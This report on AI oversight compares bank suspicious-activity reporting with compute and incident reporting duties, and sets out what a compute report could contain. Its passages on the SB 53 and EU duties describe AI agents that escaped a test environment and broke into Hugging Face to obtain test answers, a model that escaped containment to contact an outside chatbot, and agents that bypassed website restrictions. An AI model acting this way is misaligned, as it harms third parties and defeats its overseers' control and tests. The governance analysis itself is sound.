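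The designs limit this risk in different ways. Section 314(a) returns only matches, COSMIC requires several warning signs, and Data Fusion concentrates on higher-risk customers. In the UK, Schedule 7 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013* restricts what people may do with information they receive through the National Crime Agency, and makes some wrongful disclosures a crime. In a human trafficking case, Latvia's FIU told each bank only about that bank's own customers.

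The Egmont Group recommends logging who views which data, deleting personal data after a set period, and replacing names with codes until someone needs them. But it says the Austrian, German and Europol partnerships considered data protection only later. That may be acceptable for a partnership that discusses trends, but one that pools people's payment data should consider data protection from the start.

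### Large firms and weak agencies

In 2018, JMLIT's members handled 89% of British personal current accounts by volume, so the police could reach most of the market through a small number of banks. But the taskforce gave them little access to the rest, and a launderer who knew this could have moved to a smaller firm. An interviewee from the financial technology sector told researchers that many companies couldn't join because they "were considered too small". Members have to provide staff and searches at their own expense, which a small firm may be unable to afford anyway. Alerts help such firms, and the much larger membership must have narrowed the gap, but a firm that only receives alerts still can't ask the police a question. (A comparable group of AI firms would be smaller, and its members would be direct competitors.)

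Critics also worry that governments will use partnerships to avoid harder reforms. Euromoney's *JMLIT* describes a debate over "policy capture", in which banks escaped a new criminal law while the government relied more on cooperation with them. The legal scholar Benjamin Vogel argues that authorities often fail to detect criminal money because they lack the resources to assess the reports they already have.

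The FATF's 2018 evaluation gives this argument some support. The FATF praised JMLIT as an example of best practice but found that the UK had deliberately limited the role of its FIU and left the unit short of staff and computer systems. It also said JMLIT wasn't suitable for most cases. A country that copied the taskforce and neglected its FIU would help investigators with a few hundred important cases but would not improve how most reports are handled.

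### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank that learns of a police inquiry into a customer has a reason to close the account, because it gains little by keeping him and could be fined if he turns out to be guilty. But the customer may be innocent. When several banks share the same suspicion, he may be unable to open an account anywhere, and he can't challenge information he doesn't know about.

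By the end of 2024, JMLIT had contributed to more than 8,100 account closures and just over 391 arrests, or about 20 closures for every arrest. This ratio can't be used to work out how many customers were innocent, because one person or company can have dozens of accounts, as in the defence case, and some launderers live abroad.

The police can send a bank a "keep open" request, asking it not to close an account during an investigation so that the suspect doesn't learn of the inquiry. The request protects the investigation rather than the customer, who may lose the account as soon as the police finish. American rules don't require a firm to close or refuse an account because the customer is on a section 314(a) list, but they don't forbid it either.

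COSMIC gives customers more protection. A bank has to make its own assessment and can't drop a customer simply because another bank has shared a concern about him. It should also give him a chance to explain the activity that worries it, though the ban on tipping off means he may have to answer without knowing why the bank is asking.

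## What must AI firms and compute providers already report?

The AI laws in force in December 2026 mostly require developers to report on themselves, whereas banks report on their customers. No government appears to require compute providers to report which of their customers are training large models. The United States proposed such a rule in 2024 but never adopted it.

A developer knows much more about its model than the compute provider that rents it chips, but it has more reason to keep quiet about a failure. If the provider reported too, a government could at least compare the two accounts. The table lists the main duties, including New York's, which starts on 1 January 2027.

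| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, large models | Developer | Training passes 10^25 operations | Two weeks | European Commission | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement |
| EU, serious incidents | Developer of such a model | Death or other serious harm | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement |
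| California, incidents | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Law names only US recipients |
| California, internal use | Same, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | No provision |
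| New York, from 2027 | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No clear provision |
| China, public services | Provider of generative AI that could sway public opinion | Public launch | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | No known arrangement |
| China, technology exports | Exporter | Export of a listed AI technology | Before export | Commerce authorities | No known arrangement |

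### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a threshold report. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, the run would pass that threshold after about 29 days. Developers book chips well ahead, so they usually know beforehand that a run will pass the threshold, and the notice can arrive before the model is finished.

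A developer that gives notice may still argue that its model poses no "systemic risk" despite its size. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing such risk, so other governments can learn that a model exists without asking.

The duty covers developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Chinese laboratory that doesn't serve Europe has nothing to notify, and a model that a company keeps for its own research may also fall outside the Act. The Commission relies on the developer's own count of operations, and no cloud provider sends it a second figure. It can demand technical records from developers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, fine them. Operators of all but the smallest data centres in the EU report their energy and water use every year, but not who rents the machines.

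The Act's other duty is to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no fixed deadline for developers of the largest models, but a voluntary code of practice gives them two days for critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for most other harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

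### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, and reaching it would take about 32,000 of the same chips running for 90 days. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the European Commission but would not be covered by SB 53.

In California, passing the threshold makes a developer subject to the law but doesn't itself trigger a report. The developer must then report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the law recognises four kinds of incident and that three of them require actual harm. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if somebody is injured or killed as a result. In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to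 get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

An attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, tested this definition within a year. On 16 July 2026, the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment when they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site.

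A California official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena had already argued that it was doubtful at best whether the attack had to be reported. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had only used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the higher risk of catastrophe, since nobody was hurt and the losses were limited.

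Their broader objection is that a government often can't tell whether these conditions hold without an investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt. This seems right. A bank needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion to file a report, whereas under SB 53 the developer must first decide whether its own model was deceptive and dangerous.

The state's Office of Emergency Services replied that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But only a handful of companies train models this large, so California could lower the reporting threshold considerably without repeating the banks' problem of too many reports. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

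Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries might mention a worrying event that falls short of a critical safety incident, but only if the developer has assessed it. The law leaves the method of assessment largely to the developer.

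California can pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The text of the law in Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists no foreign recipient, and the provision on sharing reports doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly account of the incidents, with the names removed. A foreign government could learn from this account how many incidents California had reviewed, but probably not which company to ask about them.

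The same portal takes reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one about OpenAI's agents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else. Victims are in some ways better placed than banks to report, because they know that something has happened to them, but they may not know who did it. Hugging Face, for example, blamed an AI agent five days before anyone outside OpenAI learned whose it was.

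New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days allowed by SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The department supervises banks, so it has experience with confidential reports from private firms. But the RAISE Act, SB 53 and a similar Illinois law all define a critical safety incident the same way, and would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

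### Federal law and Congress

No federal law requires AI developers to report large training runs or safety incidents. Companies still have ordinary reporting duties, such as telling investors about a cyberattack that materially affects the business, but these duties depend on damage to the company rather than on what its models did.

In 2026 the Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. An executive order asks developers to give national security agencies early access to their most capable models, and a company that shares nothing breaks no law. The order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished the detailed framework in August but hadn't published it a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*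 (2026). Agencies may learn a good deal from early access, but outsiders can't tell what companies have agreed to share.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of these would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI firms a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

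A federal law could also leave governments with fewer reports than they receive now. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrode SB 53 without creating a federal duty to report, California's portal would lose its main purpose. Even without an override, California can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York can approve federal substitutes too, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

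### The American attempts at compute reporting

The United States nearly established a system for reporting compute between 2023 and 2025. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information on AI training and large computing clusters. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report on the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

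The order defined such a cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15, would reach that capacity. At 40% of its peak, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The government could therefore have learned from the cluster reports who was able to do a very large run, and from the training reports who was doing one. An analyst could have looked for clusters whose owners reported no training.

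In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers report. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on current activities and plans for the next six months. It expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finished the rule. Foreign governments would be unwise to build an exchange around a reporting system that rests on one president's order, because the next president can revoke it immediately.

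A separate proposal from January 2024 resembled bank reporting much more closely. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the beneficial owners of companies, and certify each year that they had a system for doing so. They would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

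The rule would have covered only foreign customers, so a provider would have reported a French company but not an American one renting the same chips for the same job. It would also have been hard to apply, because a provider can see how many chips a customer uses but not whether the resulting AI model will be good at hacking. The department planned to set out technical conditions later. If it had kept them vague and imposed large fines, providers would probably have reported every big foreign customer to protect themselves, as Takáts's model predicts for banks.

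The department never adopted this rule either. But the part about checking customers' identities came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, and revoking Biden's order didn't cancel Trump's. An administration that wanted providers to identify foreign customers could probably revive that part without a new law. Requiring reports on large training runs, particularly by American customers, would need another legal basis.

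### China's filings

Chinese developers also report to their government, but mainly about the content their products might show the public. Before launching a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion, a company must have it assessed and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This applies regardless of computing power, so even a small public chatbot must go through the process. A huge model that a company uses only internally may be exempt.

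Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have also had to report major cybersecurity incidents, within four hours in many cases and within one hour for critical infrastructure. An AI agent that broke into a Chinese company's systems could trigger this duty, and the first report might come from the victim. The rules cover cybersecurity in general, so they don't require operators to report a model that misbehaves without causing a major incident.

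On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. It also exempts technology that is already public.

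Beijing learns from export registration which technology is leaving the country and who is buying it, but little about who is training what inside China. The requirement shows that the Chinese government is willing to make AI companies disclose transactions in advance, which is more than the US government currently requires of cloud providers. Beijing has no evident reason to share these filings with anyone else, since one purpose of export controls is to keep an advantage over rivals.

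### What governments share with one another

The EU has the clearest legal route for sharing reports. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators in other countries under an agreement that protects it. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this route. As with the bilateral memoranda between financial intelligence units, each pair of authorities has to negotiate its own terms. An American partner would also need something to offer in return, and the United States currently has no mandatory reports of its own.

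AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, already work together. Ten of them, including the EU's AI Office and the institutes of the United States, Britain and Japan, launched an international network in November 2024. China's was not among them. In joint exercises, members have tested the same model and compared methods. The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release and published their findings. But the companies gave them access voluntarily, and the network has no known procedure for one government to ask another about a particular developer or training run.

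The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collects information from companies through a voluntary questionnaire based on a code that the G7 agreed in 2023. The answers describe general practices and are public, so every government, including China's, can read them. For example, the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question about whether a company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. One company answered "yes", which is useful to know but not enough for an analyst to open an investigation. The OECD also keeps a public database of AI incidents, but it draws largely on news stories, so it contains little that governments couldn't find themselves.

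Governments would also struggle to compare incident reports, because they don't agree on what an incident is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The article counts near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't, while California and the EU mostly leave them out. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common international protocols for reporting incidents. A company that operates in many countries would prefer one form to many, but common definitions would also help an international hub.

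### Would any of this have revealed OpenAI's pause?

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

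According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the pause within a week, while the pause was still in effect, so everyone, including foreign governments, could read about it before California's 15-day deadline would have passed. It is less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing.

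SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and what the model did was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, which California had already judged to be below the threshold. OpenAI might have mentioned the event in its next quarterly summary. New York's law uses the same definition and wasn't yet in force. OpenAI had no duty to inform federal officials, but could have done so under the voluntary framework.

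EU law is less clear. A brief conversation with a chatbot doesn't look like serious harm, and it is doubtful whether the Act's duty to report incidents covers a research model that isn't on the market. But OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI may interpret its European duties broadly, or it may prefer to be careful. GovAI recommends that both American states and the EU require reports of near misses and of incidents during training. That rule would have required OpenAI to report the September escape.

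Other governments could not have counted on being told. Even if California had received a report, its law gives it no clear way to tell, say, the Australian authorities. The European Commission could have told them only if it had a confidentiality agreement with them. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the authorities were not told until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of OpenAI's role only in September, from Reuters, according to Mission Local.

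Compute reports wouldn't have filled this gap. A cloud provider might have noticed that OpenAI's use of its chips fell sharply for 11 days, but that could equally mean maintenance, a finished run or a move to another data centre. The provider could not have seen the conversation with the chatbot. Governments could use compute reports to learn who can train the most powerful models and roughly when they are doing it, but they would still need reports from developers and victims to learn that a model has escaped.

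## What would a compute report contain, and what could an analyst do with it?

Four kinds of firm could report to a national AI reporting unit, and each knows something different. A chip seller knows how many chips a buyer ordered. A data-centre operator that rents out space and electricity knows which company occupies each hall and how much power it draws, but perhaps not whose work the machines are doing. A cloud provider knows which customer had which chips and for how long. A developer with its own chips knows all of this and what it was training.

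Cloud providers are probably the best place to start, because they deal with the customer for as long as the work lasts. Egan and Heim point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it.

Sales records would still help an analyst check a developer that owns its chips. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier example, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. A developer with 200,000 of them could therefore perform about 2.5 × 10^27 a year. If it reported one training run of 3 × 10^26, that run would have taken about an eighth of its annual capacity. Serving chatbot users could easily account for the rest, so sales records would show the developer's capacity but rarely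 how it was used.

### Two proposals for cloud providers

Egan and Heim took their idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their customers are and who owns them. They proposed that the US government require the same of compute providers, for customers using about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 (which the research group Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 operations). The provider would collect a company's registration papers, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general statement of purpose. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the statement, and tell the government about any customer who matched an official "high-risk" profile.

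They expected the burden to be light, since only a handful of models were that large and customers already give most of these details to their banks. They also drew a lesson about enforcement from American banks, few of which complied with their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, when regulators didn't enforce them. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

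*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes, partly from six interviews with providers, that providers already hold most of the information they need to assess a customer's computing work without reading the customer's code or data. They keep billing records, which a customer can hardly falsify. They also monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters working, and some record how busy each chip is. A provider could use this data to estimate how many operations a customer performed and to make a reasonable guess at whether the work was training.

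Neither proposal has become law in the United States, and Congress has more recently considered a narrower bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysed in May. The bill would extend export controls to the remote use of chips. The government could then make cloud providers verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence. This would push providers to find out who their foreign customers are, but it wouldn't by itself produce reports on how much compute anyone used. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that restricting access has a drawback, because the US government can currently learn something about Chinese companies from their use of American clouds. A reporting duty in only one country could have a similar drawback if it drove customers elsewhere.

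### Telling training from other work

During training, a computer processes data and then works out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much calculation as the processing. A model that is only answering questions skips the second step, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as only processing it. Large training runs also produce regular patterns of traffic between chips.

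Heim and colleagues suggested that providers ask customers what they are doing, check the answer with software, and follow up when the result is uncertain. Earlier researchers had built classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but they had mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake sent a customer's name to a regulator.

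Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a harder test, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Every second they recorded nine basic readings, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals what a model is learning. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at distinguishing training from everything else, and it misclassified about 3% of other work as training. They then spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the classifier. It still caught most disguises of a new kind, but its success rate fell to between 43% and 87% against people who had studied how an earlier version worked.

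Even a 3% error rate matters when most customers aren't training anything large. Suppose a provider has 20 big customers who are training models and 1,000 who are doing something else. The classifier would flag nearly all of the 20 and about 30 of the others, so most of the flags would be wrong. Three months of readings on one job might average out some of these mistakes, but not if the job resembles training. A provider should therefore treat the label as a reason to ask the customer about the job.

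The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, whereas a large run uses thousands. Larger runs may be easier to detect, since Rahman and Tajdari identified disguised runs on several chips at least 99.6% of the time. Their results also depend on accurate readings. A cloud provider takes readings from its own machines, which the customer doesn't control, but a developer that owns its chips could send the government false readings unless the chips had tamper-resistant hardware. Researchers are also trying to classify workloads from physical signals, as in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which would suit a monitor that doesn't trust the operator's software.

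### The fields of a report

A usable report could be short. The table shows what a provider might file about a customer that rented 10,000 chips for 96 days.

| Field | Example entry | Where the provider gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company name, registration number, address | Contract and identity check | A shell company can have genuine papers |
| Beneficial owner | Name, date of birth, nationality, share owned | Customer's statement, checked against registers | Someone else may hold the shares on the real owner's behalf |
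| Chips | 10,000 of a named model, linked in one cluster | Order and billing records | Few problems if the provider is honest |
| Period | 1 March to 4 June | Billing records | Leaves out work done elsewhere |
| Estimated operations | 3.3 × 10^25, and at most 8.3 × 10^25 | Chips, time and measured activity | Without activity data, only the ceiling is firm |
| Type of work | Training; customer declared "mixed use" | Declaration and classifier | Software can mislabel it |
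| Confidence | High for chips and period, medium for the rest | Provider's judgement | Providers may use different standards |

The provider's total would rarely match the developer's own figure for a model. A provider counts everything the customer ran, including failed experiments, whereas a developer has to decide which operations count towards the finished model. Developers disagree about which ones do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises industry guidance that lets a developer train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" without counting the teacher's training. An analyst would therefore waste time by treating every gap between the two figures as evasion.

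The unit could ask for more information when it needed to, just as an FIU can go back to a bank. The US Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have set up a similar process for developers. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would first have notified the department of a large training run or cluster, and the department would then have sent them questions. A short first report also means the unit holds fewer commercial secrets about customers who turn out to be of no interest.

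### Thresholds and suspicion

A threshold is the simpler trigger for a report. The provider adds up a customer's compute use over the past 12 months and files a report when the total passes a fixed number. A rolling total is better than one that restarts every January, because a customer could stay under a calendar-year threshold by dividing a run between two years.

Thresholds may also be easier to defend in an American court. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the US Constitution lets the government require objective figures, such as processing power and training time. It expresses more doubt about rules that require providers to assess their customers subjectively.

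Defining what should count as suspicious is harder, because training a large model is ordinarily lawful. A bank suspects that money comes from a crime, whereas a compute provider would have to suspect that the customer is breaking a legal duty, such as the EU's requirement to notify the Commission of a training run above 10^25 operations. Where no such duty exists, the provider can suspect only that the customer has lied about who it is or what it is doing.

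The Commerce Department faced this difficulty with its other 2024 proposal, on foreign cloud customers. It asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model covered by the rule, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Egan and Heim had already proposed a long list of red flags. Some suggest concealment or unusual plans, such as unclear funding, use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally take. Others concern foreign connections, such as directors affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern".

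The signs of concealment seem much more useful for this purpose than the foreign connections. The latter made sense for export controls, a large part of the paper's argument, but they would flag many ordinary researchers and miss a reckless domestic developer. They would also be awkward in an international system, since one member's country of concern might be another member.

A short list would probably be enough:

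- The provider can't establish who owns the customer.
- The pattern of use contradicts the declared purpose.
- Supposedly separate customers share a payment card, an administrator or a director.

Fines for missing one of these signs should be modest, or providers would file defensively, as in Takáts's model.

### One run and three providers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations and divides the work equally among providers in three countries. Each supplies 10,000 chips, which perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 96 days, or about 8.3 million seconds:

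10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.3 million ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations

If all three countries have a threshold of 10^26, nobody files a report. If the threshold is 10^25, each provider's customer passes it after about 29 days, and all three units receive a report with more than two months of the run left.

But each unit sees only a customer on track to use 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which is large but not extraordinary. Somebody can see the full 10^26 only by linking the three reports to the same owner.

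An analyst with one report could still do useful work. She might find that the customer is a six-month-old company with no products, and ask the provider where the company's payments come from. If they come from a parent company, she could check whether the parent has told any regulator about a large model. The customer may turn out to be a well-funded start-up with nothing to hide. If it isn't, she needs an authority to send the case to. In the EU this could be the Commission's AI Office, but the United States has no federal agency with a clear duty to follow up.

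*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how a central body could find split runs. "Structuring" is the banking term for splitting deposits. Providers would report their larger jobs to the body, labelled with a code for each customer. The body would add together jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. To catch the pieces of a run of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest collecting reports on jobs of about 10^24 operations or more.

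They would also flag customers by their rate of use. A customer would be flagged if its chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations within three or four years, however little it had done so far. That would take about 2,000 to 2,600 of the chips in this example, so each of the three customers would be flagged almost at once. But many firms with no interest in training a leading model would be flagged too.

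Seferis and Fist describe and argue for a method but do not test it experimentally, and the method assumes that the central body knows which accounts belong to the same customer. Working that out is the hardest part of the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead assumes that a cloud's many apparent customers might all be working for one actor. Seferis and Fist also expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host the largest runs, but a piece of 10^24 operations needs only about 300 of these chips for 96 days, which far more than ten companies could supply.

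Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model in different places with almost no communication. Researchers have reduced the traffic between sites about 500-fold, though their experiments used small models and 32 chips. Seferis and Fist think a frontier run would still leave visible traffic after such a cut. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers the danger more serious and suggests whistleblowers, chip tracking and forensic accounting as additional defences.

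### How many ordinary customers would report the same amount?

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 known models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. Twelve developers made the 33, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts growth from 23 such models at the end of 2024 to 165 by the end of 2028. Its growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026, including about 32 new that year.

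Many developers train more than one model, so perhaps a few dozen organisations worldwide now train models using more than 10^25 operations, some on their own chips.

But a provider that counted all of a customer's work would report many more. About 800 of the example's chips perform 10^25 operations in a year. At $3 per chip per hour, that costs roughly $21 million, which a large bank or a popular video app might spend without training anything remarkable. There are probably hundreds of such customers, and possibly more than a thousand, though nobody seems to have published a count. If the threshold were 10^24 operations, spending about $2 million would be enough to trigger a report, and the unit might receive thousands of them.

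A few hundred reports a year would be manageable. American banks and other firms file about 13,000 SARs a day, and Egan and Heim cite a 2024 FinCEN budget of $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. An AI reporting unit might need only a few dozen people, as long as they included chip engineers and investigators who can trace company ownership.

A government could reduce the number of reports to dozens by requiring them only for training. That would be risky, because the whole system would then depend on the provider's label.

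### Running models and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for the successful attempts. Generating those attempts takes much of the computing power and can look like a model answering its users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and running a model may become unreliable for regulators. It also finds that no comprehensive framework yet exists for governing the compute used to run models.

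This is a good reason to apply the threshold to all of a customer's operations and record the type of work separately. A wrong label would then affect how an analyst reads the report, but not whether she gets it. The compute a developer uses to run a model is also worth knowing because, as Heim and colleagues point out, it indicates how many copies are working and how fast, which matters if the model can do harm.

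### Firms that report on themselves, and hidden owners

Google, Meta and other large developers run much of their work in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want a reporting duty to cover these companies too, so that none can avoid it by calling its compute use internal. But each company would then be reporting on itself, like a bank that had to file SARs about its own directors. Even an outside provider may not be fully independent. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, while also selling them compute.

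The unit could compare a self-report with the chip seller's records, the electricity supplier's figures and the notices the developer files under AI laws. These sources would reveal a hidden data centre more readily than a hidden run inside a known one. To find a hidden run, the unit would depend heavily on employees willing to speak up.

Even an honest provider may have little against which to check a customer's statement about who owns it. Egan and Heim noted that American companies would soon have to tell FinCEN who controlled them, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. The rule's definition of an owner also left room for evasion. It covered anyone who held at least 25% of a company or exercised substantial control over it, so five partners with 20% each might all go unreported if they could hide who was in charge.

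Heim and colleagues suggest using the more thorough checks that banks run on risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people behind a company. Checking everyone who rents a chip this way would be too expensive, but it would be reasonable for a customer with a $20 million bill. A government that used genuine businesses as fronts could probably still deceive a provider, at least for a while.

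### Thresholds that go stale

More customers pass a fixed compute threshold every year as developers buy more and better chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (with a plausible range of 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030.

At the same time, better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with fewer operations. Seferis and Fist cite estimates of roughly a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations when President Biden's order set its threshold in October 2023 would have taken about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even a 10^25 threshold. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports doesn't have this second problem, because inflation only pushes more transactions above it each year.

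A government could instead set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run. The number of reports would stay small. According to Epoch AI, only about three notable models have used that much compute in a typical year, and its median projection for 2030 is 11. But the threshold would keep rising, and smaller developers would become able to match the previous year's most advanced capabilities without having to report.

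The choice of threshold depends on whether the unit mainly wants to know who is at the frontier or who can do something dangerous. For the second purpose, the threshold would have to keep falling, and the unit would eventually collect reports on thousands of ordinary businesses. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) similarly concludes that export controls can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

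Egan and Heim recommend that the government and industry review the threshold regularly, and say it might go up if society became better at dealing with the risks. Legislators should probably write review dates into the law, given that the US Treasury has not changed its cash threshold since 1972.

### Open sources and a group of providers

An analyst can make some checks without confidential information. Epoch AI estimates the compute behind many models from what developers publish about them or, failing that, from their scores on standard tests. The test-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a twofold gap between an estimate and the reported total would mean very little. But if a new model seems to have taken 10^26 operations and the reports about its developer add up to 10^25, the analyst has good reason to ask questions.

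This method has large gaps. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute when they answer, and it can't test unreleased models. Satellite images and building permits can reveal a new data centre, but not an individual tenant inside it. The 10,000 chips in the example might draw about 15 megawatts with cooling, which would be hard to notice in a complex that uses several hundred. Company registers, court records and job advertisements may help more because they can link a supposedly independent customer to its real owner.

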